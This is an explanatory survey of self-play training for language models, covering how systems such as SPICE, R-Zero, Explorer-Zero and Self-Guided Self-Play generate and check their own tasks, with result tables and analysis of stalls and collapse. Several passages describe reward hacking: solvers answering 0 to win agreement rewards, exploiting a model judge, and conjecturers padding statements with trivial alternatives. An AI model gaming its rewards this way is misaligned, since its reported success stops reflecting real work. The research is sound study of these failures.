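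That question also shows that a document can guarantee that a fact is real, but the proposer still has to write a question that leads to it. The passage gives 149.6 million kilometres as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the proposer chose the alien moon's distance so that the calculation would give a result near that figure. Because the four options are widely spaced, the small mismatch doesn't change which one the solver should pick. If the question had asked for an exact number, the solver would have received no reward for correct working.

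Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with the earlier systems on the same four base models, and SPICE had the highest average on all of them.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

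Another experiment with the 4B model used a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, to write the questions and trained only the solver. The score was 43.0, slightly lower than with the weaker proposer that learned alongside the solver.

Two tests suggest that the choice of reward mattered at least as much as the documents. Removing the documents lowered the score from 43.9 to 40.7. In the other test, Liu and colleagues kept the documents but gave the proposer Absolute Zero's reward, and the score fell from 44.9 to 40.7. With R-Zero's reward, it was 43.6. Absolute Zero's reward favours questions that the solver almost never gets right. A question with a faulty answer also looks hard, so this reward may suit exact programs better than questions written from a passage.

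Other systems use documents in a similar way. *DARC* (2026) gives the question-writer a target difficulty level and a written definition of each level. The question must make sense to someone who hasn't seen the document, and its answer must be unique and agree with the document. SCOPE also takes its answers from documents hidden from the solver.

### Answers from searches and simulated worlds

With a search engine, the proposer can gather its own evidence instead of relying on a fixed document. In Search Self-play, the answer to each question comes from the evidence the proposer retrieves. *Dr. Zero* (2026) starts a proposer and a solver from the same base model and has the proposer write questions that take different numbers of steps to answer. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, so it writes ones that require longer chains of reasoning.

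Neither approach suits an agent that has to change something, such as a calendar or a shopping list. Many sequences of actions might be right, and the starting screen often doesn't show which goals are possible. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli et al., 2026) therefore has the proposer carry out each task before setting it, much as Alice does in asymmetric self-play.

The proposer first explores the environment and announces a task. It then does the task, and the system saves the state of the environment at the end and after any subtask the proposer marks along the way. Finally, the proposer writes the instruction for the solver, which starts from the same initial state without access to the proposer's actions or the saved states.

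If the solver's final state matches the proposer's, it earns 1. Otherwise it earns the share of the $K$ subtasks whose saved states it reached at any point:

$$R = \frac{\text{subtasks completed}}{K}.$$

In an invented household example, the proposer picks up an apple, washes it and puts it in the fridge, marking the first two actions as subtasks. A solver that picks up the apple but doesn't wash it earns 0.5. One that washes the apple but leaves it on the table earns 1, the same as a solver that completes the task, because the formula counts only the marked subtasks. The proposer could prevent this by marking the last step too.

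Partial rewards let GRPO learn even when every attempt fails, as long as the scores differ. Suppose that failed attempts complete none of two subtasks half the time, one of them 30% of the time, and both 20% of the time. The chance that eight failed attempts all tie is then

$$0.5^8 + 0.3^8 + 0.2^8 \approx 0.4\%.$$

The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver completes the whole task half the time. It also gets a bonus for each subtask and for using different kinds of action. A proposer could increase its subtask bonus by marking pointless steps as subtasks, so a filter rejects tasks with near-identical subtasks. The number of subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 per task, and a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final result than in a version without subtasks.

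Liu and colleagues tested the method in three simulated worlds: ALFWorld, a household described in text; ScienceWorld, a set of simple experiments; and AppWorld, a collection of apps that an agent controls by writing code. The table gives the percentage of the benchmarks' own test tasks that each agent completed. Self-Challenging is an earlier method in which a fixed model writes both the tasks and the programs that check them.

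| Training | ALFWorld, 4B model | ScienceWorld, 4B model | AppWorld, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14 | 7.03 | 25.15 |
| R-Zero, adapted to vote on final states | 24.28 | 24.76 | 47.32 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.40 | 35.69 | 51.93 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.07 | 42.92 | 59.67 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.71 | 49.63 | 62.65 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.57 | 63.26 | 69.20 |

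In AppWorld, Explorer-Zero came within three points of training on human-written tasks, and the agent's score varied by about that much between repeated evaluations. AppWorld's creators had spent five months producing its data, so matching it automatically would save a lot of work. The gap was wider in the other two worlds. Training on both kinds of task gave the best results in all three, but some of that lead may come from extra training, because the agent did 200 steps of self-play after training on the human-written tasks.

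The ablation in AppWorld compares three versions of the proposer.

| Version | Tasks completed in AppWorld |
|---|---|
| Writes tasks without acting; the solver's most common final state is the answer | 29.46 |
| Carries out each task; the solver is marked only on the final state | 45.83 |
| Also marks subtasks, with partial rewards for the solver | 59.67 |

The version that only wrote tasks barely improved on the untrained model, and in ScienceWorld it scored 4.80, which was worse than no training. Carrying out the task added 16 points in AppWorld, and subtasks added another 14. Liu and colleagues caution that subtasks change which tasks the proposer writes as well as how the solver earns its reward, so the 14-point gain doesn't measure the effect of partial rewards alone. By the end of training, 22% of the solver's attempts earned nothing, compared with 39% without subtasks, which is some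 direct evidence for that effect.

Saving the final state proves that it is reachable, but not that it matches the instruction. If there are five old messages and the proposer deletes three but writes "delete all my old messages", a solver that deletes all five gets no credit for finishing the task. The filter checks only that every app or object named in the instruction appeared in the proposer's actions. Final scores avoid this problem because they come from tests that people wrote.

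SPADE, another 2026 system, generates the environments too, as programs that the solver can run. To decide which are useful, it compares the solver's performance with and without a hint. The difference is small both for environments the solver has mastered and for those it can't solve even with the hint. Much like the antagonist in PAIRED, the solver with the hint shows that a task is possible when the ordinary solver fails at it.

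### Answers from a judge

None of these checks works for essays or advice, where the only available score may come from a model. Language Self-Play is an early attempt to train models this way without outside data, and *G-Zero* (2026) is also intended for open-ended writing.

*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the usual challenger and solver. The challenger sets a task, the solver responds, and the judge scores the response. All three are trained together. The judge makes it possible to practise tasks with no single right answer, but its scores are harder to trust than Python's. The solver can earn a reward for an essay by exploiting what the judge overrates, whereas on a deduction task marked by Python it has to find the correct output. Zhao and colleagues used Python partly because learned reward models are easy to exploit. Training the judge alongside the solver might help it keep up with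 new tricks, but it could also lead both to favour the same bad answers, with no outside check to reveal the error.

### What "zero data" means

Several of these systems are advertised as training from "zero data", which in practice means that nobody supplied questions and answers for the training after pretraining. Every system still began with a model trained on human writing. The table shows what each of the best-documented systems used in place of supplied questions and answers.

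| System | Starting model | Source of tasks | Source of answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | The model, shown its earlier programs | Python | Coding and mathematics average: 40.2 → 50.4 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | A separately trained copy of the model | Most common of ten answers | Mathematics average: 42.6 → 49.1 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | The model, given a topic | Most common of four answers | Linear equations: 44.0% → 60.0% |
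| SPICE | Qwen3-4B-Base | The model, given a document | The document | Average of 11 benchmarks: 35.8 → 44.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | A trained proposer acting in the environment | States the proposer reached | AppWorld: 25.2% → 59.7% |

The results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Even on the same tests, rankings can change from one study to another. Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero averaged 49.9 and Absolute Zero 46.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Base. When the SPICE team ran both systems on the same benchmarks, Absolute Zero again averaged 46.4, but R-Zero averaged 45.0.

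Absolute Zero's "zero data" training still uses one trivial example program and a complete programming language. Python can check an unlimited number of answers without further human work, but only for problems that fit one of Absolute Zero's three formats.

R-Zero comes closest to the literal meaning of "zero" because it has no outside source of answers. People still chose mathematics as the subject, because short, objective answers are easy to compare in a vote, and set the limits of the filter on training data. A follow-up, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), drops the "zero" condition by adding a small number of human examples to the same loop.

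In Self-Questioning Language Models, the single prompt for each task contains detailed guidance. The algebra prompt asks for word problems with linear equations in up to two variables, whole-number coefficients and a unique solution, and the evaluation also uses linear equations. The coding prompt specifies the form of the input, the range of the numbers and the layout of the tests. Chen and colleagues had to revise their prompts by trial and error, which they list as a limitation.

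SPICE claims more narrowly that it needs documents but no questions or labels. Its 20,000 documents came from two collections, one of mathematical web pages and one chosen for general reasoning. Training on only the mathematical pages gave average scores of 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, while training on only the other collection gave 44.4 and 37.0. People chose the documents, and that choice largely determined what the model got better at.

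Explorer-Zero uses no human-written training tasks, example solutions or reward labels, but it needs a simulated world the system can reset and inspect. In AppWorld, this includes working apps, fictional users and their data. People also decided which differences between two states matter. In the household world, moving one apple counts the same as moving another. In AppWorld, the check ignores changes to any app the instruction doesn't mention, so an agent could complete a task, damage something in another app and still earn the full reward.

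## Why self-generated training stalls or collapses

R-Zero's mathematics scores rose for three rounds of training and then fell. Other systems in which a language model writes its own problems have followed a similar pattern. Some runs stall, meaning the model stops improving even though training continues. Others collapse, meaning the model loses abilities it had before. In both cases the training reward often keeps rising, so researchers cannot rely on it to detect the problem.

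### When agreement earns the reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied majority voting separately from problem-writing. They gave a mathematics model problems written by people but hid the answers. As in R-Zero, they treated the model's most common answer as correct, in this case from 32 attempts. A comparison run used the true answers.

The two runs improved at about the same rate at first. On two collections of problems, voting matched the best accuracy reached with true answers, which was roughly double the starting model's. On DAPO, a harder collection, voting got about 75% as far. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped, just as the reward jumped. By then the model was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

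When the reward depends only on agreement among a model's own answers, the model can earn full reward by always giving the same answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science questions with this kind of voting. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. These answers earned full reward because all the model's attempts agreed.

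An example shows how a model gets stuck. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times, and the reward for each attempt is the share of attempts that gave the same answer. If the right answer is 24, the attempts might come out as follows.

| Answer | Attempts | Reward for each | Reward minus the average (0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.50 | +0.09 |
| 24 (right) | 3 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.13 | −0.28 |

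Training makes 20 more likely and 24 less likely. If this continues, all eight attempts eventually answer 20. Each then earns 1, so none beats the average and the model stops changing. Scoring against the true answer at this point wouldn't help, because all eight attempts would score 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, for a single question, that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right.

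*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that majority voting works as well as it does because each training update combines hundreds of problems. In one batch of 256 problems, the majority was wrong on 76. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those, because the other problems in the batch had far more influence than each problem's own wrong label. Wrong labels that push the model in unrelated directions largely cancel out.

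Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted true labels. When they flipped 20% at random, the average update still pointed in the right direction. When they instead flipped 20% by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the cosine between the corrupted and true updates, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped by this rule, it was slightly negative. Whether the errors follow a pattern therefore matters more than how many there are.

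This account fits both the early improvement and the later collapse. Early mistakes differ from one question to the next and can cancel out, until the model starts answering 0 to everything and makes the same mistake on every question. The experiments covered only about 20 training steps, and training on true answers still worked better than voting. On 500 test problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers.

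Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set, for which 1% of DAPO was enough. Another was to take the votes from a frozen copy of the starting model, which kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. They also trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify by how strongly the votes agreed, without knowing any answers. This prevented collapse for three passes through the data and reached about the same accuracy as training with true answers on the whole collection.

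### A gate for the training pool

People wrote all the questions in those experiments. When the model also writes the questions, a bad one can enter the training pool and influence what the model writes next. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether stability depends more on the reward or on the data gate, the filter that decides which questions enter the pool.

Qwen3-4B-Base both wrote short Python programs with inputs and then predicted their outputs, as in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks. The gate admitted only programs that ran and gave consistent outputs, like Absolute Zero's check. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format entered the pool.

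The researchers also varied the rewards. They rewarded the solver either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts (16 in all). They rewarded the proposer more for harder tasks, with difficulty measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

A repeat of the experiment used a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole number as its answer. The model had never seen this language in pretraining. The starting model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the tiny language.

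| Gate | Proposer measures difficulty against | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
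| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, even the version in which neither role's reward used true outputs learned almost as well as the others. With it off, every Python run fell almost to zero. Solvers rewarded for agreement settled on shared wrong answers within about 200 steps. Solvers rewarded for true outputs failed because the pool filled with programs whose output nobody could reliably predict, since it depended on arbitrary details such as the order in which Python happens to list the members of a set.

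Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate is enough to keep training stable and that no reward can replace it. The Python results fit this conclusion, but there is an exception in the tiny language, whose expressions are never ambiguous. A solver rewarded for true outputs stayed near its starting score there without a gate. That test had only 150 expressions, so each score has a margin of error of up to 8 points. The gains with the gate on are therefore uncertain, but the fall to 0.18 is far too large to be due to chance.

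A gate may not always be enough. The mathematics problems in the voting experiments were mostly sound, and voting still led to collapse on them. Pu and colleagues penalized movement away from the starting model nominally ten times as strongly as in the voting experiments, which may have helped keep their gated runs stable.

They also tested a leaky gate that let in some of the failed programs, using the version with no access to true outputs. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, yet its Python test score barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. The score was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but only 0.004 with a 40% leak. This failure did not show in the average over several kinds of coding test, which at 40% was 0.329, still slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

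Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement surprisingly collapsed faster when the proposer had access to true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that a better-informed proposer writes clear-cut programs, on which the solver's attempts converge most quickly on a shared answer. The reward formula also does nothing to stop the collapse. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's true success rate, so once the solver is always wrong, every task receives the maximum reward and the proposer gets no incentive to change.

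The evidence for this effect is thin, however. In the tiny language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. According to the paper's introduction, agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which doesn't fit well with the idea that clean tasks speed up the collapse.

Even with a strict gate, learning eventually stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mainly because most were the wrong difficulty for the solver, rather than because they were invalid. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly by reusing old tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Loosening the gate didn't help, so Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding new tasks from outside.

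### Valid problems that teach nothing

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied self-play with the strictest possible answer check. They used Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Starting from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, they tried to prove as many as possible of 3,323 Lean statements.

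Copies of this model play three roles in their method, Self-Guided Self-Play. In each round:

1. For every target statement that is still unproved, the Conjecturer writes a related but simpler one.
2. The Solver tries to prove each target and each new statement eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new statement for its relevance to the target and for how clearly it is written.
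4. The Solver trains on correct proofs of statements that it proves at most half the time. The Conjecturer trains on the reward described below.

If the Solver proves a new statement in a share $s$ of its attempts, the Conjecturer's reward is

$$R = (1-s)\times\max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2-\text{complexity}) + (1-\text{redundancy})\bigr).$$

The reward is zero if the Solver never proves the statement, or if the statement is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The Guide scores relevance from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4, and sets redundancy to 1 if the statement contains unnecessary assumptions. Suppose the Solver proves a statement in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. The reward is then 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. If the complexity were 3 or 4, the Guide's whole score would be zero.

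To estimate where learning would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved at least once:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of proof attempts so far, $R_0$ is the share proved at the start, and $A$ is the level the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the value of $C$ at which the curve has made half of its gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, $A$ typically varied by about 1.1%, so they treat smaller differences with caution.

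Self-Guided Self-Play reached a final solve rate of 67.1%, 7% higher than the best ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that ordinary training never solved, though it had twice as many attempts. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The larger model had only four attempts per target, about 13,000 in all, and no training on these statements. Long practice on a fixed set of problems can therefore make up for model size on that set, but this result does not show whether the small model is better at proving new theorems.

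The researchers then removed parts of the method.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Final level of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Final level of 65.5% |
| Conjecturer never trained | Better than ordinary training, worse than the version without a Guide |
| No Guide, and the Conjecturer doesn't see the targets | No better than ordinary training |

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer produced far more statements that the Solver could train on, but the Solver proved fewer targets. After about 4 million attempts, more than 80% of these statements were long chains of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets.

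An invented example shows why Lean accepts such statements: "For every whole number $n$, either $n^2+n$ is even, or $n^2+1$ is prime, or $n^3$ ends in 7." The first part is always true, because one of $n$ and $n+1$ is even, so proving it is enough. Lean accepts the proof because it checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is worth proving. If the Solver spends many attempts on the other parts, the statement can still look hard and earn the Conjecturer a high reward, even though the Solver has mostly practised finding the easy part of a cluttered sentence.

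The Guide had a smaller effect than this failure suggests. Removing it lowered performance by 1.6 points, not much more than the uncertainty in the fit, although the full method was ahead throughout training. Showing the Conjecturer a target mattered more, since a Conjecturer with neither targets nor a Guide gave no improvement.

The Solver can also cause a stall. Training with CISPO, a method similar to GRPO, quickly reduced the Solver's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. The Solver then wrote nearly the same proof each time it attempted a statement, so it proved most statements either always or never. The Conjecturer earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. With CISPO, adding the Conjecturer and the Guide was no better than training on the targets alone. The method Bailey and colleagues chose kept the Solver's entropy stable.

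### What guided the Guide

Bailey and colleagues report that their method uses a good deal of help from people and other models, though they describe it as a language model guiding itself.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Target statements | Existing mathematics problems, translated into Lean automatically |
| Removal of easy and false statements | Two other theorem-proving models |
| Removal of statements that still looked impossible | GPT-5 mini, which cut 5,000 statements to 3,323 |
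| Scoring instructions for the Guide | The researchers, who revised them after reading generated problems in a long test run |
| 2,048 examples of correctly formatted scores | GPT-4.1 mini |
| No reward for proofs that use Lean's "try" command | The researchers, because the Solver often got caught in endless loops |

The format examples were added because the Guide had produced readable scores only 55% of the time. The scoring instructions matter more for the paper's claim, because they tell the Guide to mark down conclusions made of several unrelated alternatives, the same fault that appeared without the Guide. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can apply a rule that people wrote after looking for flaws in generated problems. It is weaker evidence that the model could have noticed such a fault by itself.

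The Guide also stays fixed during training. Bailey and colleagues expect that solving the hardest problems would require training the Guide too, because the kind of problem that helps the Solver would change as the Solver improved.

The Python and Lean studies propose different remedies because they address different failures. Pu and colleagues attribute stability to the data, and their Python gate checks whether a task is valid, meaning that it has one definite answer. Bailey and colleagues changed a reward, and their Guide judges whether a valid task is useful. Lean already checks validity in their study, so corrupted answers never enter training, and the remaining problem is that the Conjecturer drifts towards pointless statements.

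The length of training probably matters too. Judging by their published settings, Pu and colleagues' runs generated fewer than a million answers, while the Conjecturer's drift became obvious only after about 4 million. A gated Python system might show the same drift if it ran long enough. Pu and colleagues consider the two methods compatible, and a long run would probably need both.

### Measuring what is left to learn

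A more general explanation is that the loop runs out of things the model can still learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, measure this with epiplexity, a recent concept that separates patterns from noise. Suppose someone wants to record a set of data $X$ as briefly as possible, using a model $P$ of limited size and computing time. The total length is

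$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where the first term is the length of the model and the second is the length of whatever the model fails to predict. For the model that makes the total shortest, the first term is the epiplexity, and the second counts as noise. A page of repeated letters has low epiplexity because a tiny model describes it. A page of random letters also has low epiplexity, because no model helps. A set of varied but related programs scores higher, since there are patterns to learn.

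In practice, Liu and colleagues train a model on the data and add up how much its prediction error on each token falls from the token's first appearance to the end of training. If the errors on three tokens start at 3, 2 and 1.5 bits and all end at 1 bit, the estimate is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 bits.

They used this to follow a 3-billion-parameter model through nine rounds of Absolute Zero's training. These are the results for abduction, where the solver has to find an input that produces a given output.

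| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's reward | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Epiplexity (thousands of bits) | 49 | 49 | 49 | 163 | 50 | 178 | 181 | 183 | 49 |

The reward rose almost steadily while epiplexity jumped up and down. Liu and colleagues conclude that a rising reward doesn't show that the tasks contain more to learn, and the other studies support this. The jumps may come from the measurement, since the epiplexity values cluster around two levels for all three kinds of task. The estimate depends on which training pass gives the shortest total description, and it grows with every extra pass, so a small change in the data could change which pass is selected and move the estimate from one level to the other.

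Liu and colleagues propose three remedies. The proposer and verifier should improve along with the solver, so that tasks and feedback don't fall behind it. The model should gain parameters or reason for longer as the tasks become richer. And the system should look for outside information that suits the solver's current weaknesses, instead of relying on what its weights already contain. Liu and colleagues diagnose the problem experimentally but don't test these remedies. They also note that epiplexity has had little validation so far, and that data can be rich in patterns that don't help with any task.

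Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use a simpler measure to decide when to stop. After each round, they train a very small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1}).$$

Here $D_t$ is the text from round $t$, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the small model's average prediction error per token. If the error is 1.8 on the old text and 2.1 on the new, the gain is 0.3. A value near zero suggests that the new round mostly repeats the old one.

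In a 15-round run of R-Zero on a standard mathematics collection, the gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4. Common warning signs, such as the variety of the generated text, fluctuated without a clear change. The model also attempted each of 500 test problems eight times.

| Round | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once | Different correct solutions per problem |
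|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The middle column shows that the model was losing abilities. If it had only become more consistent, it would still have solved about as many problems at least once.

Wang and colleagues stop training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. Across six existing methods, this rule gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after the full 15 rounds. Picking the best round with hindsight would have given only 0.8 points more. The rule avoids most of the accuracy loss from training too long, and it needs no labelled answers.

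"Learnable information gain" detects new text, whether or not it is worth learning. Random characters would score highly because the small model would struggle to predict them, much as static attracts a curious agent. The measure can also miss real changes. With a perfectly fitted model, $C_t$ equals the difference between the two rounds' distributions plus the change in entropy. If the new text is different but less varied, the entropy change is negative and can cancel out the difference.

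Stopping early limits the damage but provides nothing new to learn. When Wang and colleagues continued training on outside data after the stopping point, the average mathematics score rose by another 2.1 points.

In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to get more out of the loop by recording the solver's mistakes. A separate model compares an attempt that lost the vote with one that won and describes where they first differ. In one case, the losing attempt had solved an equation with logarithms without checking that both solutions were valid. The proposer then writes new questions that test the same weakness. A filter removes questions whose two most common answers have similar numbers of votes.

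Without these additions, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. On the same fifth-round questions, a solver trained with the record of mistakes reached 72%, and one trained with both the record and the filter reached 75%. The record sometimes stores a false diagnosis because the winning attempt can be wrong.

Wei and colleagues delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Their method's average accuracy in mathematics peaked at 72.3% in round 5 and fell to 71.4% by round 7, while the version that wrote questions freely peaked at 69.5% in round 3. They used 600 labelled questions to choose the method's settings and the best round, although they say it uses no outside tasks.

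## What the starting model and human examples contribute

Nearly every language model that wrote its own training problems had first learned from human text. Absolute Zero improved some base models much more than others, possibly because this kind of training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has.

### Counting attempts

Researchers test this explanation with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem with solve rate $p$, the chance of at least one success is

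$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The table applies this to an invented test of two problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Solve rate, problem A | Solve rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 57% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the score on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve problem B at all.

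In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate for single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

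A model with hundreds of attempts might reach some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it answered correctly. Results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

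By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger model's written reasoning outperformed its base model however many attempts both were given, so it had learned to solve problems that the base model could not.

These researchers, several of whom also built Absolute Zero, tested training on problems written by people. Their explanation, that there is no success to reinforce if every attempt at a problem fails, applies equally to self-generated problems. They limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much longer training, or practice in an interactive environment, would do better.

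### Better steps or new abilities

The difference between reliability and ability is less clear for long solutions. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only about 1%. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem on 36% of first attempts. Each step has only become more reliable, yet the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities in this way, by making the model more reliable at sub-tasks it can already solve.

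In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model first learned several rules for transforming strings of text. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply the rules in sequences it had not seen, including sequences longer than any in that training. Next-word training on the same data did not teach it to do this.

However, *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that practised two mathematical skills separately and became good at both, but usually failed when a problem needed them together. Their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues gave their model practice in combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that training on combined tasks also improved the separate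 skills, while training on separate skills helped less with combined tasks. A proposer that writes only single-skill exercises may therefore leave its solver unable to combine skills.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the strongest reply to Yue and colleagues, because they knew exactly what their model had seen in pretraining. They trained a small network from scratch on rules for replacing one string of letters with another. The network then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and was rewarded only if the final letter was right. The hardest problems needed more individual steps than the model had room to write.

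On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned valid shortcuts. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". The trained model combined the two rules and went straight from "bae" to "a", a step that never appeared in pretraining.

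Copying the model's own successful attempts worked less well than reinforcement learning. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and copying trains the model to repeat it. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

The length limit weakens the comparison somewhat, because with more room the base model might have solved some of the hardest problems using its usual single steps. But Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits.

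In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew. They taught a small Qwen model an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic, in which some problems are easier to solve by working forwards and others by working backwards from the result. They then trained it on longer problems with reinforcement learning.

| Strategies taught first | Accuracy before, 2–5 steps | Accuracy after, 6–9 steps |
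|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | about 80% | at least 95% |

The model that knew both strategies learned when to use each, but neither of the other two models invented the strategy it lacked. This is consistent with the letter-string experiment, where every shortcut compressed steps the model already knew. Reinforcement learning can combine and shorten known steps, but there is much less evidence that it produces a strategy unrelated to them.

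A small amount of outside help can supply what the starting model lacks. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified the problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems, ten just beyond that limit and ten that the model solved only rarely. They trained the model on these solutions before reinforcement learning, and ran this process three times.

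Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the version with teacher solutions raised it by 9.8. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed every attempt, 226 became solvable, but the trained models could no longer solve 38 cases that their base models could. The two versions trained on different selections of problems, so the teacher solutions may not account for the whole gain. One of the five models, Qwen3-8B, did better without them on two of the three benchmarks.

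All these experiments used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. In that range, models trained on self-generated problems probably improve mainly because they use the base model's knowledge more reliably, and partly because they combine it in new ways when the tasks require it.

### Learning from random programs

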